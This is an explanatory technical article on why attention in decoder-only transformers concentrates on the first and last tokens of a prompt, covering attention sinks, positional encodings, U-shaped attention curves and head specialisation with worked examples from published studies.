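# Why attention in decoder-only transformers concentrates on the first and last tokens of a prompt

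## How a decoder-only transformer spreads attention over a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. Nearly all such models are decoder-only transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the transformer for machine translation. An encoder processed the source sentence, and a decoder produced the translation piece by piece. Decoder-only models drop the encoder. The decoder receives the user's text, called the prompt, as though the model had already written it, and continues from there.

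Attention carries information from one position in the prompt to another. Trained models direct much of it to the beginning and end of the prompt, regardless of what the words there mean, and less to the middle. This kind of preference is called position bias. Primacy is a preference for the earliest text, and recency is a preference for the latest. Researchers have attributed position bias to several features of the network's design and to the text that models learn from.

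### Queries, keys and values

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that vector, and its current version is called the token's hidden state. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers, while *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) examines ten models with between 28 and 80. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The feed-forward step processes every token separately, so tokens can affect each other only through attention.

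In the attention step the network multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query of token *i* encodes what sort of information would be useful at position *i*, the key of token *j* encodes what sort of information position *j* has to offer, and the value of token *j* is that information. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

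$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i,$$

and the output at position *i* is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j} v_j$, which goes through one more learned matrix.

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the score, which is large when query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query, keeps scores from growing with the size of the vectors. Softmax then exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. This turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. If one token scores 2 and three others score 0, the first gets a weight of 0.71 and the others about 0.10 each. Even when no token is useful to a query, the weights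 still add up to 1, and every token the query can attend to gets more than zero.

Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer. Large current models have hundreds or thousands in total, so any statement about "the model's attention" refers to either one head or an average over many.

The sum in the formula stops at *i* because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. During training the model predicts every next token of a passage at once, and without the mask each position could attend to the token it is supposed to predict. The network applies the mask by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax. When the model answers a prompt, its prediction comes from the hidden state of the last token, the only one that can attend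 to the whole prompt.

### Four tokens with equal scores

If a prompt has four tokens and every attention score is the same, token *i* can attend to *i* tokens and gives each 1/*i* of its attention.

| Query | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
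| Total received | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

Every query can attend to the first token, but only the last token's own query can attend to the last token. The first token therefore receives more than eight times as much attention in total, even though each query gives equal weight to all the tokens it can attend to. The same matrix is a reasonable model of an untrained network, because random queries and keys have dot products that average to zero, and *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses it that way.

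The last token's weights, in the bottom row, are all equal, so the imbalance in the column totals does not appear in the row that produces the prediction. The first token, in the top row, can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer, whatever the scores. Its attention output is therefore its own value vector with nothing mixed in, which is true of no other position in ordinary text.

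### The other parts that bear on position

A residual connection adds a step's input to its output, so a token leaves the attention step with its old hidden state plus the attention output. The token therefore keeps its earlier state even in a layer where it puts almost no attention weight on itself.

Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size. RMSNorm, the common variant, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by a learned gain. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the 2017 design normalised after each step, while most current models normalise before each step. A hidden state with a few enormous entries therefore enters the attention step at ordinary size, but those entries dominate its direction.

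The score has no term for position, so models add a position encoding. Most recent models with public weights use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair with rotation speed θ, the contribution to the score becomes

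$$|q_i|\,|k_j|\cos\big(\varphi + (i-j)\theta\big),$$

where φ is the angle between query and key before the rotation. Only the distance *i* − *j* enters, and the rotation leaves the lengths of the vectors alone, so the same query and key can match well at one distance and badly at another.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) is more direct. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) subtract a penalty proportional to distance from each score, which becomes $q_i \cdot k_j - m(i-j)$. The slope *m* differs between heads and stays fixed during training. With eight heads, it halves from one head to the next, from 1/2 to 1/256. In the four-token example, the steepest head changes the last token's flat row to about 0.10, 0.17, 0.28 and 0.46, while the shallowest leaves it almost flat. ALiBi therefore builds in a preference for recent tokens, and the strength of that preference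 varies widely between heads.

### Three quantities that can each be U-shaped

The literature on position bias uses "U-shaped" for three separate quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One is the attention weights of the final token, which show how the last position divides a total weight of 1 over the prompt, in one head or averaged over heads. In the example, this is the row where every weight is one quarter. Real models spread attention much less evenly. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) fed a model 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens and averaged the weight that the last token gave to the first. In all but the two lowest layers, that weight was high, often above one half.

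Cumulative influence is how much each input token affects the final position after all the layers. It differs from the attention weights in any one layer because each layer works on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. By the second layer, for example, the vector at position 3 already contains information from tokens 1 and 2. The usual way to track this is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers together. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret an entry of this product as the probability that input token *j* supplies the context for token *i*.

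*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) includes the residual connection by replacing each attention matrix with the average of itself and the identity matrix, which represents the state that a token keeps. The equal weighting is a convention, not a measurement. The two methods give very different results when applied to two layers of the four-token example.

| Last token, two layers with equal scores | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
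|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in each layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Influence, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Influence, with residual connection | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

For the second row, the last token in layer two takes a quarter of each vector that layer one produced. Token 1 made up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the last token's new vector is a quarter of that sum, or 0.52. The third row is U-shaped even though the attention weights are uniform.

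Rollout is a calculation about a simplified network. To measure influence in a real one, Herasimchyk and colleagues compute the gradient of the predicted next token's probability with respect to each input token's vector, which measures how sharply the probability changes when that vector changes slightly. They check the result by blanking out tokens.

The last of the three, answer accuracy by position, describes the model's behaviour. The experimenter places the document that contains the answer at different positions among irrelevant ones, asks the same question each time and records how often the model is right. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) describes the typical curve as high near the beginning and end and lower between, a pattern known as lost in the middle. The curve depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for long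 documents, has the usual dip in its word-level and paragraph-level tasks, but on a task that asks for a missing sentence, most models did best when the sentence belonged in the middle of the document. The paper's explanation, which does not involve the attention pattern, is that opening and closing sentences are similar in style and easy to confuse, whereas a sentence in the middle tends to state concrete facts that tie it to its neighbours.

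### Why one U does not imply another

In the table above, influence follows a U shape but attention weights do not. The reverse can also happen, because the size of a token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as putting all the attention, a weight of 1, on a vector of length 1.

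A token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, an older transformer without a causal mask, whose heads put large weights on the marker that separates two passages. Most of the marker's apparent importance disappeared when they multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applied to. The marker's weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads tended to give it more weight when its vector was shorter. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, a decoder-only model, the first token's value vectors are also much shorter than those of other tokens. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the importance of heads directly by removing them. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text,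 and removing the heads that concentrated most on this token did the least damage.

A token can receive a large share of the attention, supply almost no information, and still be essential to how the head works. Xiao and colleagues report that performance drops badly when a model can no longer attend to the initial tokens. They explain this by the fact that softmax weights must sum to one. If a token that was absorbing half the weight is removed, that half shifts to tokens whose values do carry content. An attention map looks the same whether or not the model draws on a heavily weighted token's content, so attention weights alone cannot show what drove a prediction.

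Older evidence supports the same caution. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient measures of importance, with a rank correlation of 0.29 in one case, and that very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction. Their models were recurrent networks, so the results may not hold for transformers.

Inferring accuracy from influence is, if anything, less secure. Influence profiles average over many ordinary texts, so a position with low average influence may still get plenty of attention when its content matches a question in the prompt. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to retrieval failures for future work, and Chowdhury states that the gradient measure does not directly measure retrieval accuracy.

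### The sink rate

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a very large attention weight in many heads whatever its meaning. Gu and colleagues turned this into a number. For head *h* of layer *l*, in a sequence of *T* tokens, they average the weight that position *k* receives from every query able to attend to it:

$$\bar{\alpha}_k^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} \alpha_{i,k}^{\,l,h}.$$

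The sink rate is the fraction of all heads in which this average exceeds a threshold ε:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{L H} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\big(\bar{\alpha}_k^{\,l,h} > \epsilon\big),$$

with *L* layers, *H* heads per layer, and $\mathbb{1}$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a model with 1,024 heads, a first-token sink rate of 0.9 means that about 920 of them give the first token more than the threshold on average. The usual threshold is 0.3. Gu and colleagues are candid that no principle singles it out; they wanted a value that was strict and did not react too strongly to the length of the text.

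The first token's average attention still depends on sequence length. With equal scores, it is 0.52 in a four-token sequence, 0.34 with eight tokens, 0.21 with sixteen and 0.07 with 64. A head with no preference for any token would therefore count as a sink head at a threshold of 0.3 in any sequence of nine tokens or fewer. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. With sixteen copies of the same token and a looser threshold of 0.2, they found high sink rates that disappeared at greater lengths. Sink rates can be compared safely only at a fixed length. Gu and colleagues use 64 tokens, where 0.3 is about four times what an even spread would give.

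The strength of an attention sink depends on the content of the text as well as its length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a calibration run on a small model in which sink strength rose from 0.095 to 0.438 when the share of randomised, and so useless, positions in the text increased from 15 to 50 percent. This was a single run, but it suggests that a sink measurement depends on the kind of input as well as the model.

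The sink rate is also of little use for measuring recency, because the average for the last position contains only the weight that the last token gives itself. Studies of recency have to look at the final token's weights across the whole prompt.

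## Measured attention weights across a long prompt

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) plotted the final token's attention weights across prompts made of documents and coined the term "U-shaped attention bias."

### Twenty documents and one answer

The researchers used Vicuna-7b-v1.5-16k, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that accepts up to 16,000 tokens. Each prompt contained twenty Wikipedia passages and a question from NaturalQuestions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. The question appeared both before and after the passages. One passage, the gold document, held the answer. The other nineteen were the passages that a search system rated most relevant among those without the answer, in decreasing order of relevance. The researchers placed the gold document tenth and studied the questions that the model then got wrong.

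Hsieh and colleagues averaged the attention weights from the final token to each document's tokens, across all 32 layers and all 32 heads in each layer. Documents near the beginning and end had higher averages than those in the middle. The most relevant distractors came first, so their relevance could have caused the high average at the beginning. To test this, they shuffled the documents, and the U-shaped pattern remained. Shuffling also lowered the average at the tenth position, which had always held the gold document before, so content had some effect too.

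Wrong answers also tended to draw on the documents that received more attention. The researchers matched each wrong answer to the document it shared the most words with, giving rare words more weight, and treated that document as the one the model had most likely used. In 526 of 712 cases (74%), that document was in the half that received more attention, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is a correlation, and position may not explain all of it, because a distractor that resembles an answer could attract attention and end up in the response wherever it is in the prompt.

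### Relevance plus position

To separate the two influences, Hsieh and colleagues assumed that the attention a document receives increases with its relevance and with a bias specific to its position, and depends on nothing else. Two predictions follow. If one document gets more attention in third place than in ninth, any other document should too. If document A gets more attention than document B when each is in third place, A should also get more than B when each is in ninth. On 100 questions with twenty documents each, the first prediction held for 83% of the pairs they checked and the second for 72%. Unrelated orderings would agree about half the time.

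They then chose the simplest formula that fits the assumption, in which the two influences add:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x, k) = \mathrm{rel}(x) + \mathrm{bias}(k) + \epsilon,$$

where *x* is the document, *k* its place and ε is noise. If this is right, the gap in attention between two documents should be the same in every place, because the bias cancels. The researchers measured the gap for many pairs of documents in two places each, and the two sets of gaps had a rank correlation of 0.76.

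That is decent support for a simple formula, but not for addition in particular. A rank correlation compares only the order of the gaps, not their size, and a formula that multiplies relevance and bias did about as well, at 0.75. Some evidence favors multiplication. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In layers 15 to 20, the model attended to the requested pair wherever it was in the list, but less when it was in the middle, and this drop was larger for longer lists. The other pairs received little attention in any position. A constant added bonus for favored positions would have raised their attention too, so in these layers position seems to scale relevance up or down.

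### Subtracting a dummy document

The additive formula gives a way to remove the bias. Hsieh and colleagues put a dummy document with no relevant content in each place and recorded its attention. Subtracting that from the real document's attention in the same place cancels the bias term:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x,k) - \mathrm{Attn}(x_{\mathrm{dummy}},k) = \mathrm{rel}(x) - \mathrm{rel}(x_{\mathrm{dummy}}),$$

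leaving out the noise. The dummy's relevance is the same for every comparison, so it does not affect the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents in first, middle and last place receive 5.5, 4.0 and 4.2 units of attention, and the dummy receives 5.0, 2.0 and 4.0 in the same places. Raw attention ranks the first document highest. After subtraction the scores are 0.5, 2.0 and 0.2, and the middle document wins easily.

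The test was whether the gold document, placed in the middle, ranked among the top three by attention. With twenty documents, it did so 21% of the time using raw attention and 68% using calibrated attention. With ten documents, the figures were 36% and 74%. Picking three documents at random would include the gold document 15% of the time with twenty documents and 30% with ten, so raw attention was only slightly better than guessing. Vicuna's attention carried information about which document mattered, but the effect of position was large enough to hide it.

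Hsieh and colleagues next changed the attention weights while the model was answering. They converted the calibrated scores into shares with a softmax, then rescaled the attention on each document's tokens to match its share, keeping the total attention on documents fixed. They did this only in the last 16 layers, because changes in early layers could make the output unstable. They tested two chat models, Vicuna and Tulu-2-7B, on NaturalQuestions and on SynthWiki, whose articles about fictional people were written by GPT-4. With twenty documents, the percentage of correct answers changed as follows.

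| Model and dataset | Gold document 1st | Gold document 10th | Gold document 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, NaturalQuestions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu, NaturalQuestions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Accuracy rose by 8 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle. The gains at the ends are harder to explain by the removal of the U-shaped attention curve. Flattening the curve should take attention away from documents at the ends, which fits Vicuna's loss in the top left cell, but most of the other end positions improved. The method probably sharpens the contrast between relevant and irrelevant documents as well as correcting for position. At the temperature used, the softmax turns a difference of 0.0001 between two calibrated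 scores into a roughly sevenfold difference in weight.

In a more recent test, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the value of such a correction varies a good deal between models. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* starts from a method that sorts documents by the attention they receive, with the most attended last, and runs the model again. The researchers estimated a position curve from the less attended documents in each prompt, corrected for it, and tested whether one round of sorting could then replace five. The prompts held about 166 SynthWiki documents. LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct scored 94.8% with and without the correction, because sorting by raw attention had already moved the gold document to about place 165. The correction raised the accuracy of YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k, which has a severe recency bias, from 47.2% to 55.8%, but five rounds of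 sorting reached 70.7%. An automated research system produced the study and tuned its settings on the evaluation questions, so even the gain for YaRN may be overstated.

The result for LLaMA looks odd next to Vicuna's, since Vicuna's raw attention hardly distinguished the gold document from the other nineteen. The distractors probably explain much of the difference. SynthWiki's distractors are random articles about other invented people, while those in NaturalQuestions are the closest matches a search system could find. A position bias of the same size does less harm when documents differ a lot in relevance.

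### A first-token spike and a raised first document

Hsieh and colleagues put the question before the first document, so the first token, where the attention sink usually sits, is not part of any document. The left arm of their U-shaped attention curve therefore reflects ordinary early text, whose weights are tiny compared with those of a sink. *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias* (Qiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for both in Llama-2-7B. Across twenty documents, the average weight per token stayed below about 0.0016, while the beginning-of-sequence token of a random 2,000-token sequence received 0.33. If a study counted that token as part of a 150-token first document, the token alone would add 0.0022 to the document's average, more than the average for any of the twenty documents. The study would then report a preference for early text that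 came from a single token.

Qiang and colleagues also found that average attention per document barely distinguishes positions in the middle of the prompt, so they counted how many of each document's tokens were among the 30% most attended in the prompt. This count was also U-shaped across document positions for Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B. They split the bias term of Hsieh and colleagues into a part that rises towards the end and a part that falls from the beginning, and attributed the U to these opposite trends. But opposite trends alone don't produce a U, because a rising straight line and a falling one add up to another straight line. The falling part must also be steep at first and then level off, and the rising part must steepen near the end.

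A plot of documents also omits much of the final token's attention to its neighbours, because the prompt ends with the question, which comes after the last document. The best figures for this local attention come from Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, who measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from novels. Oskin first set aside the sinks, which he defined as the start marker, the first 64 positions, newlines and any other token that took more than 5% of the attention in a window. They received 60% of all attention. Of the remainder, 52.5% went to the query's own token and the 64 before it, and 35.7% to content and function words farther back.

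About 21% of all attention goes to the near tokens and about 14% to the far ones. The U-shaped curve over documents describes how a model divides roughly that 14%. These numbers are only a rough guide to question answering, because Oskin averaged over queries inside running prose and counted newlines throughout the window as sinks, so the 60% of attention that goes to sinks does not all go to the beginning.

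### The edges of a list

The U could follow distance from the ends of the prompt or the edges of the set of documents. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the average attention from the question's tokens to each document in ten open models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral, DeepSeek and InternLM families, and found a U in all ten. When they removed the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that twenty documents ran together into one block of text, the U disappeared.

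Yi and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the documents as a set and attend to its boundaries. Their experiment counts against an effect of distance alone, because the text at both ends stayed in place. It is less clear that the models recognise a set. Punctuation and labels attract attention themselves, and deleting them removes those tokens as well as the boundaries they mark. Keeping the same number of punctuation marks but scattering them at random would help distinguish the two explanations.

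*Robustness is Important* (2025) measured attention in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts containing ten or twenty worked examples of a prediction task. At both lengths, with different examples in each, attention from the output to the examples formed a U, with more on the first and last examples than on those in the middle. Attention also formed a smaller U within each example, where the variables listed first and last received more than those between them. A preference for the two ends of the whole prompt would not produce a separate U within every example.

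### Where the rise at the end is strong, weak or absent

Qwen2.5-7B is among the ten models whose attention over documents is U-shaped, but another measurement of the same model shows no rise at the end. *FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) measured its attention on a 4,096-token transcript of an agent using tools, after ordinary fine-tuning on such transcripts, and averaged it over all 28 layers and every token in the agent's responses. The first five tokens received 30.1% of the attention, while the system prompt, user messages and tool outputs together received 13.5%. The plot by position shows a spike at the first token and almost nothing elsewhere.

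Much of the contrast comes from averaging the weights by absolute position. Each response token's neighbours are at different places in the transcript, so averaging spreads a strong preference for nearby text along the horizontal axis. Only the first token is in the same place for every query. The remaining 56% of the attention is also spread over some four thousand positions, so it looks like zero beside the spike. A flat right-hand side in such a plot is therefore weak evidence against a preference for recent tokens. The plot also comes from only one transcript.

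Heat maps, which keep every query separate, avoid this problem. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents them for models with 4 billion parameters, on eight texts of 8,192 tokens. Tokens attended most to themselves and their near neighbours, but this preference weakened at later positions, which the researchers call locality decay. The total weight on a token and the four before it fell in the same way. Some of that fall would occur even with equal scores, because five tokens would share 0.5% of the attention at position 1,000 and 0.06% at position 8,000. The decay may also partly reflect use outside the trained range, since the models had trained on sequences of only 2,048 tokens and their predictions got worse beyond about 4,096. The maps show little about the first token, because each cell averages 64 positions in each direction.

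*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) gave Llama-2, Bloom and GPT-2 prompts made of one repeated word. In Llama-2, which uses RoPE, and Bloom, which uses ALiBi, the first-token spike disappeared and attention was nearly uniform, with a slow decline over long distances. GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token's initial state, kept its spike. The steep rise towards neighbouring tokens in ordinary text must therefore depend heavily on the tokens being different.

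| Model | Attention measured over | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-16k (Hsieh and colleagues) | documents | raised | raised |
| Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Tulu-2-7B (Qiang and colleagues) | documents | raised | raised |
| Ten open models (Yi and colleagues) | documents | raised | raised, but flat without punctuation and labels |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k (Tang and colleagues) | documents | no separate figure | strong |
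| Mistral-7B (Oskin) | single tokens | large spike | strong within 64 tokens |
| Decoder with 4 billion parameters (Zhang and colleagues) | blocks of 64 tokens | too coarse to tell | strong early in the text, weaker later |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Pei and colleagues) | single tokens, averaged over queries | large spike | absent |
| Llama-2, Bloom (*Attention Needs to Focus*) | one repeated word | no spike | weak |

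Nearly all of these profiles also average over heads, which can differ sharply. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) found that randomly chosen heads in Llama, Qwen2.5 and Yi models had a clear first-token sink, while heads selected for their response to a vector inserted near the end of the prompt put more of their weight on the final tokens.

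## Differences between layers and between heads

Attention averaged over heads can be concentrated on both the first and last tokens even when no single head's attention is. Suppose a model has two heads and a prompt has ten tokens. When the final token attends to the prompt, head A gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token, and head B gives 0.9 to the last three tokens. Each head spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens.

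| | Token 1 | Each of tokens 2–7 | Token 8 | Token 9 | Token 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Head B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The average in the bottom row is U-shaped, but head A favours only the beginning and head B only the end. A single head that favoured both ends could produce the same average, as could a head that behaved like A on half of the texts and like B on the other half, averaged over all the texts. Trained models contain heads of all three kinds.

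### Heads that favour one end or both

Heads like B seem to be a minority. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, sinks received 60% of all attention, so the average head gave 40% to ordinary text. A third of the heads accounted for half of the attention to ordinary text, so these heads gave it about 60% of their attention on average, and the other heads about 30%. At most about one head in seven could have ignored the sinks completely. These figures depend on Oskin's broad definition of a sink.

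Many heads attend to both ends of the prompt. *DuoAttention* (2024) divides heads by whether they use the middle of a long text. Its "streaming" heads attend mainly to recent tokens and to sinks, while its "retrieval" heads also attend to relevant tokens from much earlier. In a preliminary test, the model had to recall a passkey from a long text while some heads had no access to the middle tokens. Accuracy dropped sharply when the retrieval heads were restricted this way but hardly changed when the streaming heads were.

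*DySCO* (2026) describes retrieval heads as heads that concentrate on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is generating, and reports that they make up less than 5% of all heads. This helps explain why attention averaged over all heads is a poor guide to the document that matters. If 5% of a model's heads put all their attention on one document of 150 tokens, they would add only about 0.0003 to its average weight per token, compared with averages of up to about 0.0016 in Llama-2-7B.

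Heads that favour recent text do so over different ranges and for different reasons. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues studied the twelve heads in the first layer of GPT-2 in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025). They split each attention score into parts that depend on the tokens, on their positions or on both, and calculated these parts from the learned weights without running the model. Head 7 (counting from zero) gives high scores to nearby positions and to tokens that form a word with the current one. For the fragment "iens", its best match in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is "sap", as in "sapiens". Head 1 scores highest when the two tokens are identical. On real text, with the query at position 500, head 7 attended mostly to nearby tokens and head 1 to the query's own token, so both gave most of their attention to the end of the text.

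The first position also has an unusually high score in this layer because of layer normalisation. But as the text grows longer, the scores of nearby tokens rise above it, and the softmax then gives the first token very little attention. The same head can therefore have a first-token spike in a short text but not in a long one.

Across all of Mistral-7B's heads, Oskin found that 8.1% of the attention to ordinary text went to the immediately preceding token and 18.1% to the seven tokens before that. Function words 65 or more tokens back received 17.3%. Some of the best-known jobs of attention heads accounted for very little of the total. The token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token received 1.7%, which is the pattern of an induction head, a head that helps a model continue a phrase it has seen before. The matching quotation mark or bracket received 0.1%.

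Attending over a range of distances may be useful in itself. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of GPT-2's size on artificial languages with complex grammars. Some of the attention the models learned depended on distance, and some depended on the boundaries between grammatical units, which could be hundreds of tokens apart. They also built a variant with fixed attention weights, which averaged past tokens evenly over windows of various lengths. On the hardest grammar, the KL divergence between this variant's predictions and the true probabilities was about a quarter of that for the standard GPT-2 design. The standard design uses learned absolute positions, and models with relative or rotary encodings did better than the variant, so the result does not show that fixed windows are a good substitute for attention in general.

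*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and much larger model, with 109 billion parameters, that shows a similar mix of shared and specialised behaviour. Each query can attend to only 16 blocks of 128 tokens. The heads in each layer form four groups, and each group chooses its own blocks. In the two layers whose block choices the researchers plotted, all four groups consistently chose nearby blocks and the first block, but differed in which distant blocks they chose. In two other layers, all eight sampled heads gave a substantial share of their attention to the first token.

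The design partly builds in the preference for nearby text, since it always includes the block that contains the query. It does not guarantee that the first block is included. An early version forced every group to include the first block, and the model still selected that block after the researchers removed the rule.

### Active and dormant heads

The heads above may also behave differently on different texts. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active on a token if its output significantly changes that token's hidden state, and dormant if its output is close to zero. A dormant head gives nearly all its attention to a sink, usually the first token, whose value vector is very short.

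They first showed this in a transformer with one layer and one head, trained on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence begins with a start marker and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. Normally the next character is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from Shakespeare's text. Three characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers, and the character after a trigger repeats the one before the trigger. For example, if the sequence reads "h" and then "t", the next character is "h".

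The normal rule needs only the current character, so the feed-forward step can handle it alone, but copying needs attention. After training, the head attended to the preceding character when the current one was a trigger, and mostly to the start marker otherwise. The start marker's value vector was the shortest in the sequence.

Guo and colleagues then switched off each part of the network in turn. Without the feed-forward step, normal predictions became nearly random, while copying stayed much better than chance. Without the head, copying became worse than a random guess and normal predictions did not change, so the head mattered only after triggers. Averaged over all tokens, its attention would peak at the first token and again near the query, although it rarely attended to both at once.

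The main example from a real model is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, which attended to sinks on Wikipedia articles and to other tokens on GitHub code. Setting its output to zero increased the model's prediction error considerably on code but barely on Wikipedia. This is stronger evidence than the attention pattern alone that the head contributes mainly on code.

It is less clear how many heads switch in this way. Guo and colleagues write that many do, but they chose head 25 because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret, and they present only two more, both from the same layer. Head 28 shows the reverse pattern, with more activity on Wikipedia than on code. Head 20 is dormant on some texts and active on others, with no visible difference between Wikipedia and code. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) sets the outputs of all supposedly dormant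 heads to zero at once. It also scores heads by their value vectors and outputs as well as their attention weights.

Sink rates also depend on the mix of text in the sample. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention on prose and 0.05 on code. In a sample with equal amounts of each, its average is 0.475, so it counts as a sink head at the usual threshold of 0.3. In a sample of code alone, its average would be 0.05, well below the threshold.

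A dormant head sometimes attends to another token as well as the first. Guo and colleagues ran OLMo-7B, a model whose developers published its weights from many stages of training, on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the first token and the full stop together soon received between 0.9 and 1 of the attention, averaged over heads, and stayed in that range for the rest of training. Results were similar for 128 Wikipedia extracts of eight tokens each. In texts this short, the first two of eight tokens would together receive about 0.6 of the attention even if each token attended equally to itself and all earlier tokens, but the measured share is well above that.

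On prose, Llama 2 also has two sinks, the first token and the first punctuation mark, whereas Llama 3.1 has only the first token. Guo and colleagues suggest that the amount of code in the training data explains the difference, because punctuation carries more meaning in code. They estimate that code made up at most 8% of Llama 2's training data and about 17% of Llama 3.1's. The comparison covers only a few models, which differ in many other ways. Guo and colleagues also propose that heads concentrate attention on these tokens because growing attention weights and shrinking value vectors reinforce each other during training.

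### Sinks at different depths

Most models that researchers have examined lack strong sinks in their lowest layers. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports that Llama-2-7B and a 160-million-parameter model trained from scratch both attend to nearby tokens in early layers and to the initial tokens in deeper ones. A second small model, identical except that every training text included a dedicated sink token, concentrated on that token in all layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that attention to the first token stays low in the initial layers and jumps around layer 2, where the length of that token's hidden state also jumps.

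*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked the formation of sinks during training in three models with about a billion parameters each, across ten checkpoints. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers, rather than in layer 2, and spread outwards in both directions. The two lowest layers never acquired any. In one case layer 2 had no sink until about 49% of the way through training, more than 100 times later than the middle layers.

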